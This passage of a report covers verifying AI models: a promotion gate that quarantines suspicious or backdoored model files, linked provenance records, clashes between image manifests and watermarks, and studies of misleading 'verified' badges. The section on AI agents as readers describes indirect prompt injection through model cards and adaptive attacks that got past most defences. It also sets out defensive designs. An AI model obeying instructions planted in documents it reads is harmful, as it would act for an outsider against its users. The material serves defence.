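A verifier should still refuse a model if it sees a credible warning. This rule breaks the monotonic principle, but deleting the warning only returns the verifier to the decision it would have made without the rule. The in-toto specification recommends monotonic policies but doesn't require them, so it permits this exception.

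The principle also applies to fields, because software that follows the in-toto specification ignores any field it doesn't recognise. A field that limits or cancels a result, such as "withdrawn", therefore has to be in the format from the start or come with a new document type. Draft and final results need separate types for the same reason.

### A promotion gate for AI models

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes applying such policies at a "promotion gate", a checkpoint that a model must pass before an organisation trains it further or deploys it. The gate would check two groups of claims. Training claims describe the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and run that produced the model. Release claims cover the model's identity, file format, any embedded code, scan results, basic tests and the permissions it needs.

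The gate can allow, quarantine or block a model. It checks the file format, verifies any signatures and provenance records, and scans the files for malicious code. It can also use reports from security tools that monitor the model as it loads. In the paper's worked example, a team downloads a model with no identified signer, in a format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing, such as a signature or a safer format. If the team then loads the model in an isolated environment and it tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block the model.

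Quarantine is a sensible response to missing evidence, because an unsigned model may be harmless. But the example isn't fully monotonic if block ranks below quarantine, because removing the report about the outside server would move the model from block back to quarantine. A hurried reviewer might then approve it. The gate should therefore require a clean loading report before anyone can release a high-risk model from quarantine.

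Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the gate. They plan to try it on compromised software packages, malicious model files and models with backdoors, and to measure its speed and false alarms. They propose measuring coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. This could overstate how well the gate works, since a triggered rule may only quarantine a model that a person then releases. They also accept that scanning can't reliably find subtle backdoors.

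### Linked records in TAIBOM

A gate can check a training claim more thoroughly if the claim links to further signed records. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue et al., 2025) proposes a Trusted AI Bill of Materials that links such records. Each training dataset has its own record, and another record groups the datasets used in a run. A record of the trained system links this group to the training code and the resulting weights, and a final record links the weights and their configuration to the code that runs the model. Each record has a digest and a signature, so a verifier can follow the links from a deployed model back to its data.

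If somebody finds a security hole in a training library, an organisation can also follow the links in reverse to find every model trained with that library. An ordinary model card can't support this search because it describes the training in prose.

The TAIBOM team has released a toolkit, but its evaluation only compares TAIBOM's features with those of model cards and two standard formats for bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX. It does not measure speed, error rates or use in a real organisation. The comparison also understates what CycloneDX can do, since CycloneDX allows signatures. TAIBOM's real advantage is its specific set of links between data, training and deployed model.

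Safronov and colleagues list detecting poisoned training data among TAIBOM's uses, but a digest can only reveal changes made after signing. If the data was already poisoned when its owner signed it, every later check will succeed. They acknowledge that "trusted" here does not mean secure. They leave for future work how to recall records when a dataset turns out to be compromised. For now, the links can identify the affected models, but nothing in TAIBOM makes a verifier stop accepting them.

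One proposal for datasets too large to sign conveniently is to sign digests of a sample of the data. If the sample covers 1% of the blocks, a change to one random block has a 99% chance of going unnoticed. With a hash tree, like the one in a transparency log, a single signature would cover every block. The owner would have to read the whole dataset once to build the tree, but training requires reading the data anyway.

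### When a manifest and a watermark disagree

Two pieces of evidence can each pass their own check and still conflict. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) studied pictures with both a C2PA manifest and an invisible watermark, a hidden signal in the pixels that identifies the picture as AI-generated. They call it an "Integrity Clash" when a valid manifest mentions only human editing but the watermark indicates AI. A signer can create one without a stolen key or broken signature by leaving out the field that discloses AI generation. According to the paper, C2PA permits this omission.

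The team generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and prepared seven versions of each, 3,500 in all. The first version had neither a watermark nor a manifest, the second had only a watermark, and the third had a watermark and an honest manifest. The fourth had a watermark and a manifest that described an edit without mentioning AI. The last three were copies of the fourth, one compressed, one cropped and one put through a simulated screenshot.

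The watermark, Meta's Pixel Seal, contains 256 bits. The detector reported a watermark if it recovered more than 75% of them correctly. It recovered 99.9% on average from watermarked pictures before alteration, and never less than 90% after an alteration. From unmarked pictures it recovered about 50%, as expected from guessing. If each bit were an independent coin toss, the chance of an unmarked picture reaching 75% would be below 1 in 10^14.

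When the team uploaded a watermarked picture to the public Content Credentials Verify website, the result depended entirely on the manifest. The site identified the picture as AI-generated when it had the honest manifest, but described it as edited and did not mention AI when it had the misleading one. It did warn that it didn't recognise the issuer of the team's home-made certificate, but a certificate from a recognised authority would have avoided that warning.

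The proposed cross-check reads both signals and combines them:

| Valid manifest? | AI watermark? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No evidence either way |
| No | Yes | Probably AI-generated, history unknown |
| Yes | No | The manifest is the only evidence |
| Yes, and it discloses AI | Yes | The two agree |
| Yes, but it doesn't disclose AI | Yes | Contradiction |

The cross-check classified all 3,500 pictures correctly, including the 2,000 with contradictory signals. This is weak evidence of how it would perform in practice, because the team created both signals, knew which watermark to look for, used no camera photographs, and tested only one, particularly robust watermark. An attacker who removes the watermark also removes the contradiction, and the picture then looks like any other with a valid manifest. The experiment does show that a deployed checking tool can miss a conflict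 that a simple comparison would reveal.

A manifest that doesn't mention AI and a watermark that indicates AI may both be accurate, since a person can edit an AI-generated picture. The manifest misleads by omission, so a checking tool should report both findings without calling either one false. A policy should treat the conflict as a reason for quarantine. The same applies when two evaluators publish very different rates for one model, because the cause may be an error or just a difference in their prompts.

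### Security badges that people ignored

After checking a claim, software often shows a person a badge or the word "verified". The best evidence that such a display can achieve little comes from web browsers. For years, browsers showed a company's name beside the web address if its site had an extended-validation certificate, for which an authority confirms that the company legally exists. People were supposed to notice if the name was missing from a fake site.

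Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested at Google whether people rely on a website's verified company name. For two weeks, Chrome hid the name from 1% of its users and kept showing it to another 1%, with millions of people in each group. If people relied on the name, those who couldn't see it should have been more cautious. But both groups submitted forms at almost the same rate (43.5% of visits), were about equally willing to let Chrome fill in their card details, and stayed on pages for similar lengths of time.

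There were two exceptions. People who saw the name clicked for information about the site on only 0.25% of page loads, but this was more often than the 0.02% in the other group. One of the 20 most popular sites with these certificates received fewer visits per user when its name was hidden, though the team couldn't rule out ordinary differences in browsing.

In a separate survey, the team showed 1,242 people in the US and UK a login page for PayPal or HSBC. Some saw the company's name with the wrong country beside it. The wrong country made no significant difference to how comfortable they felt logging in, and at most 8% of any group mentioned the country.

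The field experiment tested the effect of a missing name on genuine sites with correct addresses, so it doesn't show that the name was useless in every attack. When Chromium, the project behind Chrome, announced that Chrome 77 would move the name into a menu, it conceded that no single study was conclusive. But it argued that the research as a whole showed the badge did not protect people as intended, and that the badge took up space and could display confusing names. According to a proposal to Mozilla to do the same in Firefox, browsers were also starting to treat security as normal and warn only about its absence. Thompson and colleagues also favour warnings that interrupt people, such as a full-page alert, over reassuring symbols that people have to notice.

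### What people take "verified" to mean

People may also give a symbol a meaning it doesn't have, as they did with the browser padlock, which meant only that the connection to a site was encrypted. *It builds trust with the customers*, by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, reports a survey of 1,880 people in which 89% misunderstood the padlock. RTÉ describes a separate survey of 463 people, in which 63% thought they knew what it meant but only 7% did. Some believed it meant that the site was trustworthy or free of viruses. According to TechSpot, Google announced in 2023 that Chrome would replace the padlock with a neutral settings icon.

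The same problem affects signed claims about software. Fox, Harris and Ingram (2025), in *Style Guide for Attestations UI/UX*, studied how three large software registries could display these claims. They use "verified" to mean only that the registry has confirmed that a package's signed claim came from the source its maintainer had set up. They advise registries to state clearly that this check shows where a file came from, not whether it is safe.

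According to OpenSSF's *Style guide*, words such as "verify", "approve" and "confirm" led test participants to believe that a package was safer and more official. Links to build records had a similar effect on people who didn't know how to use them. Most participants accepted the label "trusted publisher" and assumed that the registry or another company was taking responsibility. Security experts wanted to know who the publisher was and what it was vouching for.

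OpenSSF reports that these displays "tested well", but making people feel safer is only good if the package is safer. Its research found that a badge without words helped only people who already understood signed claims, and that others had to guess what a short label meant. The research consisted of interviews and usability tests, so it can identify misunderstandings but not show how common they are.

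OpenSSF's mock-ups use a sentence that names the registry, the file, and the service that uploaded it. They also separate facts that the registry controls from text that the package's author wrote. A model hub could likewise keep checked evaluation results apart from the developer's model card, so that readers don't assume the hub has checked both.

There is less evidence about content credentials, the label that websites use for C2PA manifests. In a 2023 experiment with 595 people in the US and UK, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues found that provenance information often made people doubt deceptive pictures and videos, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images. But incomplete or invalid provenance sometimes made people disbelieve honest media. Participants also confused the reliability of the provenance with the truth of the content. A website that displays an expired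 certificate as a general failure could therefore lead people to disbelieve a genuine picture.

Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* warns of attempts to exploit such confusion by making genuine media appear synthetic, or synthetic media appear genuine. It calls these reversal attacks. To limit them, it recommends that websites show which part of a picture someone edited, so that a small AI edit to the background is less likely to discredit the whole photograph.

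The report also recommends that public tools display only high-confidence results by default, meaning a valid C2PA manifest or a watermark that leads to one. Investigators could see the weaker evidence separately. This avoids many false alarms, but a tool that followed the advice too strictly could hide the conflict in an Integrity Clash, where the manifest is valid and the only contrary evidence is a watermark that doesn't lead to a manifest. Tools should therefore make an exception and show contradictions by default. The report leaves detailed user studies to later work and recommends that C2PA or its members support them.

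### AI agents as readers

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as downloading files or running programs. A company might ask an agent to choose a model from a public hub, and the agent might read model cards and evaluation results to decide. Agents introduce a risk that ordinary software doesn't have. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, so words in a document can influence the agent as if its user had written them. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues demonstrated this attack, called indirect prompt injection, against working applications in 2023.

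A valid signature on a model card doesn't remove the risk, because it doesn't give the signer authority over the reader's agent. The signer may also be dishonest or may have included someone else's text. For instance, an evaluation record can quote benchmark prompts and the tested model's replies. The agent should treat all such text as information rather than instructions, even when the signer is on its trusted list.

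Telling the agent to ignore instructions in documents helps, but not reliably. In 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time by adapting their attacks to each defence. A safer approach is to keep the untrusted text away from the agent. Ordinary software verifies the claim, applies the policy and passes on only typed fields, whose possible values it knows in advance:

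| Part of the 2.4% claim | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Signer | The name in the verifier's own list |
| Subject | "Match" or "no match" with digest d |
| Result | Two whole numbers, 12 and 500 |
| Test dates | Dates in a fixed format |
| Language and length of conversation | Codes from a fixed list |
| Notes and model card text | Nothing |

A labeled field can still contain unsafe content. For example, a "benchmark name" field that accepts any text could contain a paragraph of instructions, so the software should replace the name with an entry from its own list. It should also reject impossible values, such as 600 harmful replies to 500 prompts.

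Typed fields can still contain false numbers, and leaving out the notes may remove an important limit on the claim. The format therefore needs codes for the most common limits, such as "English only" or "single message only". If a signer marks a limit that has no code, the software should send the claim to a person instead of dropping the limit.

Sometimes the agent needs information that is available only in prose. Willison proposed in 2023 that a second model, which can't take actions, should read the untrusted text. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, develops this idea by tracking where each piece of data came from and limiting what the agent may do with it. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The second model can still be fooled into giving a wrong answer, but it can't pass hidden instructions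 to the agent if it may only answer "yes", "no" or "not stated".

The agent also shouldn't be able to overrule the policy. If the check fails, the loading software should refuse the model, whatever the agent concludes from the documents.

### Three ways to display the 2.4% result

A model hub could show people the evaluator's result as a green tick, as a bare score or as a sentence.

| Display | What it tells the reader | Likely misreading |
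|---|---|---|
| Green tick and "Verified" | Some check succeeded | The model is safe, or the hub endorses it |
| "Harmful replies: 2.4%" | The measured rate | The rate applies to every version, language and kind of attack |
| A sentence with signer, subject, date and scope | Who tested which files, when and how | The test covers everything that matters |

The sentence might read, "Evaluator A found harmful replies to 12 of 500 single-message English prompts (2.4%) in the model files with digest d, tested on 26 to 28 October 2026." A second sentence should add that the test did not cover longer conversations, other languages or compressed copies. The hub can shorten the digest on the page and link to the full claim. If the user's files don't match d, the hub should replace the result with a warning that it belongs to another version, because a small grey note would be easy to miss.

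The tick is the worst of the three because it shows only that the signature is valid. A claim that reported 60 harmful replies would get the same tick. The bare score shows the result, but it suits only readers who already know the test. The sentence is best for a person making a decision, although the browser studies suggest that many people won't read it. Software should therefore enforce the important conditions before the model loads.

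No published experiment appears to have compared these displays for AI evaluations, though one would be cheap to run. Researchers could show each version to a separate group and ask whether the model had passed a test in other languages, whether the hub had checked the result, and whether the model was safe. If 60% of people misunderstood the tick and 40% misunderstood the sentence, about 100 people per group would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
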